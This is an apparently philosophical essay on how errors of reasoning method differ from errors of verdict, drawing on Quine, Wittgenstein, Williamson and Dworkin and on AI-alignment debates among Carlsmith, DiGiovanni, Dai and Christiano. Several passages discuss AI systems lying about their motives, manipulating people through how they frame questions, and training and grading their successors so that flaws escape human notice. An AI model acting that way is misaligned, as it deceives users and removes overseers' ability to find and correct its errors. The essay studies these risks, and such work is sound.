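Sometimes a reasoner can find a conflict within their method without outside help, as Ames could when his probabilities added up to 135%. A method can also fail its own test. If a woman believes only what an experiment could confirm, and no experiment could confirm that principle, then by her own standard she shouldn't believe it.

She might say, however, that the principle is a policy she has chosen rather than a belief, so it no longer rules itself out. If she admits the conflict, she still has to work out what to change. She could drop the principle or add an exception for principles. The absence of conflict shows even less, since Boyd's mistaken probabilities were consistent.

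**Failure on questions with known answers.** Suppose a man accepts an explanation whenever it gives him a satisfying sense that everything fits. We could test him on 100 explanations of things that scientists understand well, half of them true and half invented. If he accepts 45 of the true ones and 40 of the false ones, his sense of fit should raise the odds that an explanation is true by a factor of only 45/40, which would take a probability of 50% to about 53%.

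He could reply that his sense of fit works better in ethics than in chemistry. We can't rule this out by testing him on more chemistry, but he now needs some reason to believe it. Likewise, a good score in chemistry wouldn't have shown that he is reliable about ethics.

Carlsmith makes a related point about training AI systems. Forecasts about the distant future are hard to check, but researchers can grade a system's short-range forecasts once the results are in and use those as a guide. In philosophy, and above all in ethics, no such results ever come in. Philosophers may move towards a consensus, but that doesn't show that the consensus is right.

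We can sometimes tell that someone is making mistakes without knowing the right answers. Suppose two people who use different methods disagree on 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions, each of which has a right answer. One of them is wrong each time they disagree, so they have made at least 30 mistakes between them, and at least one of them has made 15 or more.

But we can't tell which of them is at fault, and each will have grounds by her own method for blaming the other. They may also share a method but have different information, so we should give them the same facts before drawing conclusions about how they reason. A permissivist about priors would add that both may be rational even if they still disagree after that. Comparing their views also won't reveal the mistakes they share, since they agree about those.

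A debunking argument explains why a method would mislead, and can show that someone's evidence is worthless. For example, a doctor who judged pain by movement would have seen no pain in newborns given a muscle relaxant, however much they felt. Once he knew how the drug works, he could see that their stillness was not evidence about whether they were in pain.

Debunking is easy to overuse because a clever critic can make nearly any belief sound accidental. A useful debunking explanation should predict which beliefs are wrong, not just give a reason to suspect all of them.

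Suppose a critic suspects that the man with the sense of fit really responds to good prose. We can test this by giving the man explanations in chemistry. If the critic is right, the man should accept well-written false explanations and reject clumsy true ones. If he does, we also learn which of his philosophical opinions to recheck, namely those he took from the best writers. This is stronger evidence than his poor score alone, because it gives us some reason to expect the same failure in subjects where nobody can grade him.

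### Correcting verdicts, changing rules and keeping decisions reversible

The remedy depends on the fault. Gray needs someone to correct the wrong doses one by one, and perhaps a quieter room. Hale needs a new conversion, and someone still has to recheck her earlier doses.

People who change their method of reasoning can easily forget this last step. The credulous man might stop accepting whatever he can't refute and still believe that his investment can't lose money. If more careful reasoning led him to conclude that he should sell, he might even use the old belief as evidence against the new method.

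Changing a rule is also riskier than correcting a verdict. Suppose a clinic's rule for reading scans gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A critic proposes a new rule, which will be wrong 2% of the time if she has understood the problem and 40% of the time if she hasn't. If q is the chance that she has understood it, the new rule is better on average only if

0.02q + 0.40(1 − q) < 0.10

This requires q to be above about 79%. If the clinic is less sure than that, it could use both rules for a while and investigate the scans where the rules disagree.

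When nobody can tell whether a method is bad, people can try to avoid decisions they couldn't undo. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in February 2026, William MacAskill argued that we shouldn't aim for one specific vision of utopia. We don't know enough about what the best future would be, and locking in today's best guesses may also lock in errors we can't yet see.

Keeping a decision reversible is useful only if someone is likely to notice the mistake. Suppose a museum is 80% sure how a damaged face in a painting originally looked. Repainting it correctly has a value of 10, and repainting it wrongly has a value of −100. With permanent paint, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12, so the museum would do better to leave the damage alone.

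Removable paint costs an extra 3, but a later curator who noticed a mistake could remove the paint, reducing the loss from 100 to 10. If someone is certain to notice a mistake, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 − 3 = 3. If nobody ever will, it is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 − 3 = −15, which is worse than using permanent paint. The museum should use removable paint only if the chance that someone would notice a mistake is above five in six. If it trains all its future curators to judge faces exactly as the present ones do, that chance may be close to zero.

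### Leaving hard questions to AI systems

Some people hope that AI systems will do this later checking for us. The systems could postpone anything irreversible until they were wiser than we are. In *Clarifying 'wisdom'*, DiGiovanni (2025) asks what "wiser" would mean. He calls a concept a *wisdom concept* if our views on it help define what a catastrophic mistake is, but nobody can clearly verify those views by objective means. His list includes standards for good philosophy, rational belief, decision theory, and what to do when unsure which of these standards is right.

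He illustrates the problem with an imaginary conversation between two copies of an AI that is as capable as possible at everything people can check. They are considering *acausal trade*, which means cooperating with distant agents they can never contact, on the grounds that those agents may reason as they do. The first copy estimates a 0.213 probability that a certain kind of distant agent makes decisions similarly. The second asks why it trusts the principles behind that estimate. The first answers that they have worked well, but the second objects that it needs principles to decide what counts as working. They think of asking more copies of themselves, then of idealising the views their developers held in 2030, but they don't know what "idealise" should mean.

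DiGiovanni admits that this is a caricature. His serious point is that the first AIs people defer to will shape the views of later ones. An AI that is good at everything we can check, and has no wish to take power from us, may still lack the attitudes we would endorse towards things we can't check. Deferring to it might then mean "garbage in, garbage out". Like Hale's auditor, its successors would be checking conclusions with the same conversion that produced them.

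An AI could also make its method permanent by accident. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, an AI tries to leave room for better judgement by committing itself to doing whatever the wisest version of its present self would have wanted. But it defines that version as one that keeps its current principles for choosing priors. Later it stops believing that it should reason with priors at all, but it has already committed itself to the conclusions of a version of itself that still does.

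DiGiovanni thinks people may need to clarify some of these questions before they build advanced AI, even if only at a high level. He doesn't say that they must resolve all of them first, and he leaves open how much of this work to do.

### Whether most philosophical mistakes are survivable

Carlsmith's January 2026 essay, *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, amounts to a reply. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote it in a personal capacity. He agrees that a good future probably depends on right answers about consciousness, ethics and decision theory. But he denies that people need those answers now, or even need to know what procedure would produce them. He thinks they have to take the next few steps well, and that this has always been their situation.

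He points out that people get philosophical questions wrong all the time, including whether something they said was dishonest, and still carry on with their lives. Such mistakes can do harm, but they threaten the whole future only if they permanently commit us to the wrong course. The strangest cases may also matter least. If you value life and can't decide whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, the pattern probably has little of what you valued in living things. The worst things an AI could do, such as killing everyone or lying about its motives, don't take sophisticated philosophy to recognise as bad.

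Carlsmith distinguishes an AI's *capability* to do philosophy in ways people would endorse on reflection from its *disposition* to do so. He expects sufficiently advanced systems to acquire the capability, so he worries more about the disposition. A system might be able to predict exactly how people would extend the concept of honesty to a new case, yet extend it differently itself.

Carlsmith thinks we could leave some difficult subjects, such as how to settle space, until trustworthy AI systems can help us with them. He makes an important exception for manipulation, because we would need those systems not to manipulate us while they helped. An AI that wants to avoid manipulating people will meet cases that nobody has thought about, and it may not be able to ask for help. Suppose it can predict that a person will approve of its plan if it asks one way and object if it asks another. Its choice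 of how to ask then determines the answer.

Carlsmith suggests training AI systems on excellent examples of human philosophy, especially those in which someone has to apply a principle to a new situation in practice. He also suggests that researchers study how the systems behave when they reflect on their own views, and inspect their reasoning as well as their conclusions. Inspecting the reasoning could help with errors of method. If the auditor had asked Hale to show her working, he would have seen the number 2, though he would still have needed to know that it was wrong.

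Dai replied in a comment that the essay underestimates the difficulties, because human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive and there is nothing trustworthy to check it against. He added that people disagree so much that many human ways of doing philosophy must be wrong, so copying them faithfully isn't obviously safe. He thinks it may be too late to stop if AI systems become better than people at most other things while their philosophy lags behind or is distorted.

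### The dispute over cost

Dai had been having a version of this argument for years. Armstrong (2016) claimed in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* that an AI learning human values would have to do moral philosophy exactly as a human would, although nobody can define what that means. In the comments, Dai worried that AI would speed up the activities people understand best, such as proving theorems and playing chess, long before it helped with moral philosophy.

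Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that he tentatively thought the total harm from philosophical error would be "modest over the next subjective century". A subjective century is roughly as much thinking as people would do in a hundred years. AI systems that think a hundred times as fast as people could do that much in one year. Christiano accepted that people's poor understanding of some questions, such as how far to slow down progress to reduce the risk of extinction, might do harm. But he thought researchers should treat philosophical method and the control of AI as separate problems.

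In another exchange, Christiano told Dai that he presumes errors are not astronomically harmful until someone gives a reason to think they are. Dai suggested that large nuclear arsenals might already be such a reason, since people may have built them partly because they were wrong about how much to care for distant strangers and future generations. Christiano thought that better philosophy would reduce the nuclear danger only very slightly, and far less than a more peaceful world would. He allowed that new technology might eventually make philosophical errors catastrophic.

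Christiano's presumption is reasonable for errors that people can recover from, and Carlsmith is probably right that this includes most of them. Neither point helps much with an error that also prevents people from noticing it. If AI systems with a bad method train their successors and grade those successors' work, a subjective century of thinking might pass without anyone finding the fault. The harm would then depend less on how many questions the systems got wrong than on whether someone with a different method could still object.

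Dai later added that the AI systems might themselves provide a way out if they realised that they were bad at philosophy and understood why this was a reason to pause. He expects them to lack this insight by default, but thinks that giving it to them may be somewhat easier than making them competent at philosophy. A system with this insight would resemble Lewis's magazine that recommends a competitor. It could recognise its weakness without knowing the right answers, for example by noticing that its conclusions changed whenever someone reworded the question.

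## Arguments that the distinction collapses

Saying that Gray needs someone to correct her doses while Hale needs a new conversion assumes that errors of method differ from errors of verdict. Several of the best-known arguments in twentieth-century philosophy suggest that they don't, or that nobody can draw the line between them.

### Quine on revising any belief

Suppose Ames tells 98 women with positive mammograms that each has a 90% chance of having cancer. He should expect about 88 cases, but the cancer register later lists nine. Something he believes must be wrong, but the register doesn't show what. He could decide that the register is incomplete, that the laboratory mixed up the samples, that his rule of inference is bad, or even that the arithmetic is wrong.

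W. V. Quine thought that all our beliefs are in this position. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he argues that our statements about the world face experience "only as a corporate body". When experience conflicts with them, we have to change some of them, but we have a lot of choice about which. We can keep any statement by changing enough others, for instance by claiming to have hallucinated. We can also give up any statement, even a law of logic. Quine mentions a proposal to simplify quantum mechanics by dropping the law that either a statement or its denial is true, and he sees no difference in principle between this and Einstein's replacement of Newton's physics. If Quine is right, no special group of beliefs makes up our method, and Ames can revise or keep his rule like any other belief.

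Quine was arguing partly against Carnap, whose *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) separated questions asked within a *linguistic framework* from the question of whether to adopt it. A framework is a way of speaking with its own rules, including rules for testing statements. Whether there is a white piece of paper on the desk is an *internal* question, which we answer by looking. So is whether there is a prime number above a hundred, which we answer by calculating. Whether physical things or numbers are real at all is an *external* question. Carnap thought it had no true or false answer, because to call something real is to say that it fits into the framework, and this makes no sense when applied to the framework itself. In his view, we can only ask whether the framework is efficient, fruitful and simple to use.

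The distinction would be sharp if an error of verdict were a false answer within a framework, and an error of method were a choice of framework that is unwise but not false. A hospital's rules might count a patient as being in pain only if she says so. Under those rules, it would be correct to say that newborns are never in pain. The staff's mistake would be adopting rules that are useless for deciding who needs relief.

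Quine agreed that people choose on grounds of convenience whether to talk about abstract objects such as classes, but only if they choose scientific hypotheses in general the same way. Whether there are classes seems more a matter of convenience, and less a matter of fact, than whether there are brick houses on Elm Street. He thought this difference was "only one of degree" and reflected which statements we would rather change when we observe something unexpected.

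Many philosophers think this refuted Carnap, although Bird (2003), in *Carnap's internal and external questions*, argues that it leaves his central points untouched. Philosophers also disagree about what a framework is. Broughton (2021), in *Carnapian frameworks*, discusses Matti Eklund's view that a framework is just a natural language, such as English. On that view, Carnap is not much help here, because Ames and Boyd speak the same language but reason differently.

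The best reply to Quine is that his account needs rules too. He calls the laws of logic "simply certain further statements of the system". But Ames has to draw an inference from his beliefs to see that nine cases conflict with them, and Carroll's regress shows that Ames can't replace every inference with further statements. Quine also says that people try to change their system as little as possible and keep it simple. Someone who changed as much as she could after every surprise would be revising badly, whatever she ended up believing.

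So Quine gives us reason to think that any rule can be revised, but not that there are no rules. He also didn't think the rules needed support from outside science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Willard Van Orman Quine* quotes him declining to justify science by "some prior and firmer philosophy". We have to correct a bad rule using other rules, as Gigerenzer did when he taught the gynaecologists to count women.

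### Wittgenstein's river bed

Many of the notes in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* discuss Moore's claim to know such things as that he had hands. Wright (2004) examines the notes closely in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*. Wittgenstein writes that he didn't get his picture of the world by checking that it was correct. He inherited it, and he uses it to tell true from false. He compares thought to a river in which some propositions harden and form a channel for the others, though hard ones can become fluid again and the bed can shift. People may test a proposition at one time and use it as a rule for testing at another.

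Suppose you count thirteen satsumas and seven bananas in a bowl, then count all the fruit together and get 21. You decide that you miscounted or that someone added a piece. As Wright points out, you don't take the result as evidence that 13 + 7 might be 21. You are using 13 + 7 = 20 as a rule for judging your counts. People can use ordinary facts this way too. If you glanced down and seemed to have only one hand, you would normally distrust your eyes. But if you had just woken from surgery on a badly injured hand, you would look to find out whether you still had it.

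The belief that newborns feel no pain can change roles in the same way. Dunn held it as an ordinary factual premise and gave it up when studies showed that babies' pain pathways work. Suppose a colleague instead treats it as a rule for interpreting what he sees. When a baby screams at a pinprick or its stress hormones rise, he calls the response a reflex, because newborns feel no pain.

*River bed of Thoughts* (2023) takes such changes to be the main point of the metaphor. If Wittgenstein is right, we can't permanently list the propositions that belong to our method, but testing still differs from being tested. Someone can be a witness in one trial and a juror in another, though the two roles remain different. Wittgenstein distinguished the movement of the water from a shift of the river bed, though he denied that the division was sharp.

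A critic could say that the colleague is just more certain than Dunn. Wright considers this objection to the example of the hands, and answers that if your certainty outweighs what you seem to see, you are ranking a lifetime of having two hands above a glance, and you can't get that ranking from experience alone. Dunn's colleague similarly ranks what he learned at medical school above the scream.

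A proposition can also be part of a method and a factual claim at the same time. Historians can treat old documents as evidence about the past only if the earth has existed for a long time. As Wright notes, this belief helps determine what counts as evidence, but it is also a claim about the world and might be false. If everything came into being five minutes ago, with misleading traces of a past, historians have both a false belief and a worthless method.

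### Whether an error about method is just more bad philosophy

Williamson (2025), in *Reflecting on One's Own Philosophical Practice*, defines metaphilosophy as philosophical reflection on philosophy, and so as part of philosophy rather than something above it. He thinks that people who go wrong about philosophical method have usually gone wrong about something more general. For example, the logical empiricists held that a statement is meaningful only if it is true by logic alone or can be confirmed by experience. Critics pointed out that the principle itself meets neither condition.

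Williamson sees a bigger problem in the theory behind the principle, which required every sentence to have one standard method of checking it, though most don't. We can check whether Jo is at home by phoning, knocking or looking through the window, and nothing in English favours one of these. The theory failed when applied to philosophy because it was already wrong about everyday and scientific language.

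On this view, a metaphilosophical error is a first-order error about philosophy, much as other errors are about French history. This is compatible with some errors about philosophy having unusual effects on the rest of it. Williamson agrees that metaphilosophy "can sometimes command the rest" and gives an example from his own work.

Most people immediately reject the sentence "If there were a largest prime number, it would make no difference to mathematics." But there can't be a largest prime, and standard theories count a conditional like this as true whenever its first part is impossible. Many able philosophers thought such sentences refuted those theories. Williamson suspects that a mental shortcut misled them. We readily accept that a largest prime *would* make a difference, assume that two opposite conditionals can't both be true, and so reject the other one. This shortcut usually works,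 but mathematicians sometimes prove that something is impossible by showing that if it were so, some claim would be both true and false, which means accepting two opposite conditionals.

Williamson says that many semanticists resist his account, but if it is right, a single shortcut produced a family of mistaken counterexamples, and philosophers who dropped one of them could easily have produced another. They needn't have held any false theory about philosophical method. Their error in method was a habit, and a habit doesn't become a false philosophical belief just because metaphilosophy is part of philosophy.

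In an online discussion, someone put a simpler version of the objection to Dai, asking whether a meta-level solution that also gives us the answers could trivially be viewed as an object-level solution. Dai agreed, but said working on the method first may make the answers easier to reach. He compared this to factoring a large number, where looking for an algorithm is much easier than trying to factor the number directly.

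A small number is enough to show the difference. To factor 8,051, you could try one divisor after another, or you could look for two squares that differ by 8,051:

8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7) = 83 × 97

The method is as much a part of mathematics as the answer, but it also applies to other numbers. Miscalculating 90 + 7 makes only that answer wrong, whereas someone who thinks that a² − b² equals (a − b)² will get the next problem of that kind wrong too.

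Dai also guessed that errors of method might be more likely to correct themselves. He thought people's ordinary way of making decisions clearly wouldn't lead them to the correct decision theory, but their way of doing philosophy could plausibly lead them to the correct method eventually. If so, the builders of an AI might not need to find every flaw in its philosophical method. But this works only if the rest of the method can reveal the flaws, and a method that is sound by its own standards may never reveal them.

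### Dworkin on stepping outside morality

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked the idea that we can stand outside morality and judge whether its claims are true in *Objectivity and Truth* (1996). In *Justice for Hedgehogs*, a 2011 Carnegie Council talk, he describes an argument about abortion. A says abortion is always wrong. B says it is sometimes a duty. C says it is the woman's decision but not a moral one, because a fetus is like an appendix. D says all three are mistaken because there are no values in the universe, and so no truth about such questions.

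If D is right, a woman who has an abortion does nothing wrong, which A denies. So on Dworkin's view, D has taken a moral position and owes the others a moral argument for it, even though he thinks he has stayed out of the dispute. Dworkin calls D's kind of doubt "unearned skepticism".

If all claims about the status of morality are themselves moral claims, mistakes about how to do ethics might just be moral mistakes. For example, Dworkin could say that the woman who ignored her intuition about the footbridge because it came from emotion simply held a bad moral view about which feelings to respect.

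Some philosophers deny that every such claim is a moral one. *Mind-independence* is the claim that what is right or wrong doesn't depend on how anyone responds to it. *I Can't Relax! You're Driving Me Quasi!* (2017) argues that we can understand this as a claim about what the world contains. In a reply published by BEARS, an online review service, Simon Blackburn doubts that Dworkin has freed even his own view from metaphysics.

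We can keep the distinction without settling that dispute. A review on Jotwell, a site about legal scholarship, describes a strong form of Dworkin's position, which includes the rule that only moral claims can justify moral claims. This is a rule about evidence, and someone who tried to prove from brain scans alone that we should push the stranger would break it. Even if Dworkin is right that the rule belongs to morality, breaking it would still be a mistake about which arguments to count. If we persuaded her that pushing the stranger was wrong, she could still draw her next moral conclusion from another scan.

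### What could make a method wrong

Ames's rule gives false answers about cancer, as we can see from the register. But if no philosophical method is correct independently of us, it is unclear what could make one an error.

Carlsmith asks a similar question in an essay on why people who don't believe in objective moral truth should bother with systematic ethics. Such a person might find three claims plausible:

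- It is wrong to let a nearby child drown to save an expensive suit.
- It is permissible to buy the suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child.
- There is no morally important difference between the two cases.

The three claims can't all be true, so a believer in moral truth has to give one up. But an anti-realist, who thinks there is no moral truth to get right, might ask why we shouldn't keep all three and do whatever seems right each time. One objection is that slaveholders could have defended themselves in the same way. Carlsmith points out that the anti-realist hasn't yet explained what it means for the slaveholders' policy to be wrong.

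She could say that a method is wrong if it conflicts with a person's other commitments. This test needs no outside standard, and Ames fails it when his probabilities add up to 135%. But if consistency is only a preference, people who don't share it have made no mistake. Carlsmith observes that philosophers treat consistency as a strict requirement instead. He is also dissatisfied with the usual warning about *money pumps*, series of trades that leave someone with inconsistent preferences back where she started but poorer. A method can also be consistent but terrible, like that of the reasoner with infinite λ, who never contradicts herself but learns nothing from the draws.

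A method can also fail by the aims of the person using it. Wittgenstein thought it made no sense to say that people have always played a game wrong. Wright replies that we can exempt the rules of a practice from criticism only if the practice has no further point, and that the point of enquiry is to find truths and avoid falsehoods. The reasoner with infinite λ wants good forecasts, so her method is bad even though she will never discover this by using it. But people with different aims escape the criticism. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander as saying that if a clever proof showed that his moral commitments required seagulls to peck out his eyes, he would just switch to other commitments. If all he wants from ethics is to avoid terrible conclusions, this method suits him very well.

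Finally, a method might be wrong because its user would reject it on reflection. Someone could then be mistaken even if her views are consistent and she is getting what she wants. But she also needs a method for reflecting, and if she uses the one in question, she may approve of it forever. We could specify that she reflects with more facts, more time and better critics, but we would need views about method to choose those conditions. Carlsmith also worries that if whatever people conclude at the end of reflection is thereby right, people whose reflection led them to want as many bricks as possible would be right to want that.

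| | Ames, with 45% false positives | Infinite λ, wanting good forecasts | A man who believes whatever comforts him and wants only comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts with other commitments? | Yes, his probabilities total 135% | No | Not if his beliefs fit together |
| Fails by own aims? | Yes, he misinforms his patients | Yes, though she can't tell | No, while the comfort lasts |
| Rejected on reflection? | Probably, if he counts the women | Not if she reflects by the same rule | Depends on what counts as reflection |

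For anyone trying to find something out, the most useful test seems to be whether she fails by her own aims, because that doesn't depend on her noticing the failure. The test is less useful in ethics, where people are partly trying to find out what to aim at. An anti-realist will probably need to rely on reflection in ethics, and accept that two people could reflect carefully and end up with different methods without either being mistaken.

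### A difference of kind, of degree or of role

These arguments count more strongly against some versions of the distinction than others. The strongest version divides propositions into two permanent kinds, those that belong to our method and those we judge by that method. On a weaker version, which is close to Quine's own view, propositions differ only in how reluctant we are to revise them. On a third, the difference lies in how a particular person is using a proposition at a particular time.

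| | Two permanent kinds | Degree of reluctance to revise | Role for a person at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quine: people can revise anything | Fails, unless Carnap can defend his frameworks | Survives | Survives |
| Wittgenstein: the line moves | Fails | Survives, if reluctance can change | Survives, because roles can change |
| Williamson: metaphilosophy is philosophy | Fails if method has to lie outside philosophy | Survives | Survives |
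| Dworkin: claims about morality are moral claims | Fails in ethics, if he is right | Survives | Survives |

None of these versions explains what makes a method wrong, so an anti-realist who adopts any of them still needs one of the answers above. There is still a sharp difference between believing a sentence and being disposed to infer by a rule, as Boghossian argued about modus ponens. But this is a difference between states of mind, so it doesn't sort propositions into two kinds.

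The version based on degree survives every objection in the table, but it sorts errors badly. You would be extremely reluctant to give up your belief about your own name, yet you may seldom use it to judge anything else. Wright separates propositions that work as rules from those supported by so much evidence that giving them up would be catastrophic, but both rank near the top of a scale of reluctance. Conversely, a student might try out a bad rule of inference for a week, fully prepared to drop it, and she would still be reasoning by a bad method.

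A comparison Quine added to a later edition of *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* illustrates the version based on role. He says that asking which truths are really postulates is like asking which points in Ohio are starting points. A town is a starting point only for someone's journey. Similarly, "newborns feel no pain" is a rule only for someone who uses it as one, as Dunn's colleague does.

This version can seem to make errors of method too common. The nurse who thinks eight grams of a painkiller is safe might conclude that a colleague's chart, which gives the limit as four, is wrong. She is using a false belief to test something, but it would be odd to say that she has a bad method. What she does when she checks the label again and finds the same limit of four matters more. If she believes the label, she had only a false premise. If she decides that this label and the next are both misprints,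 she is using her belief as a rule, and more labels won't correct it.
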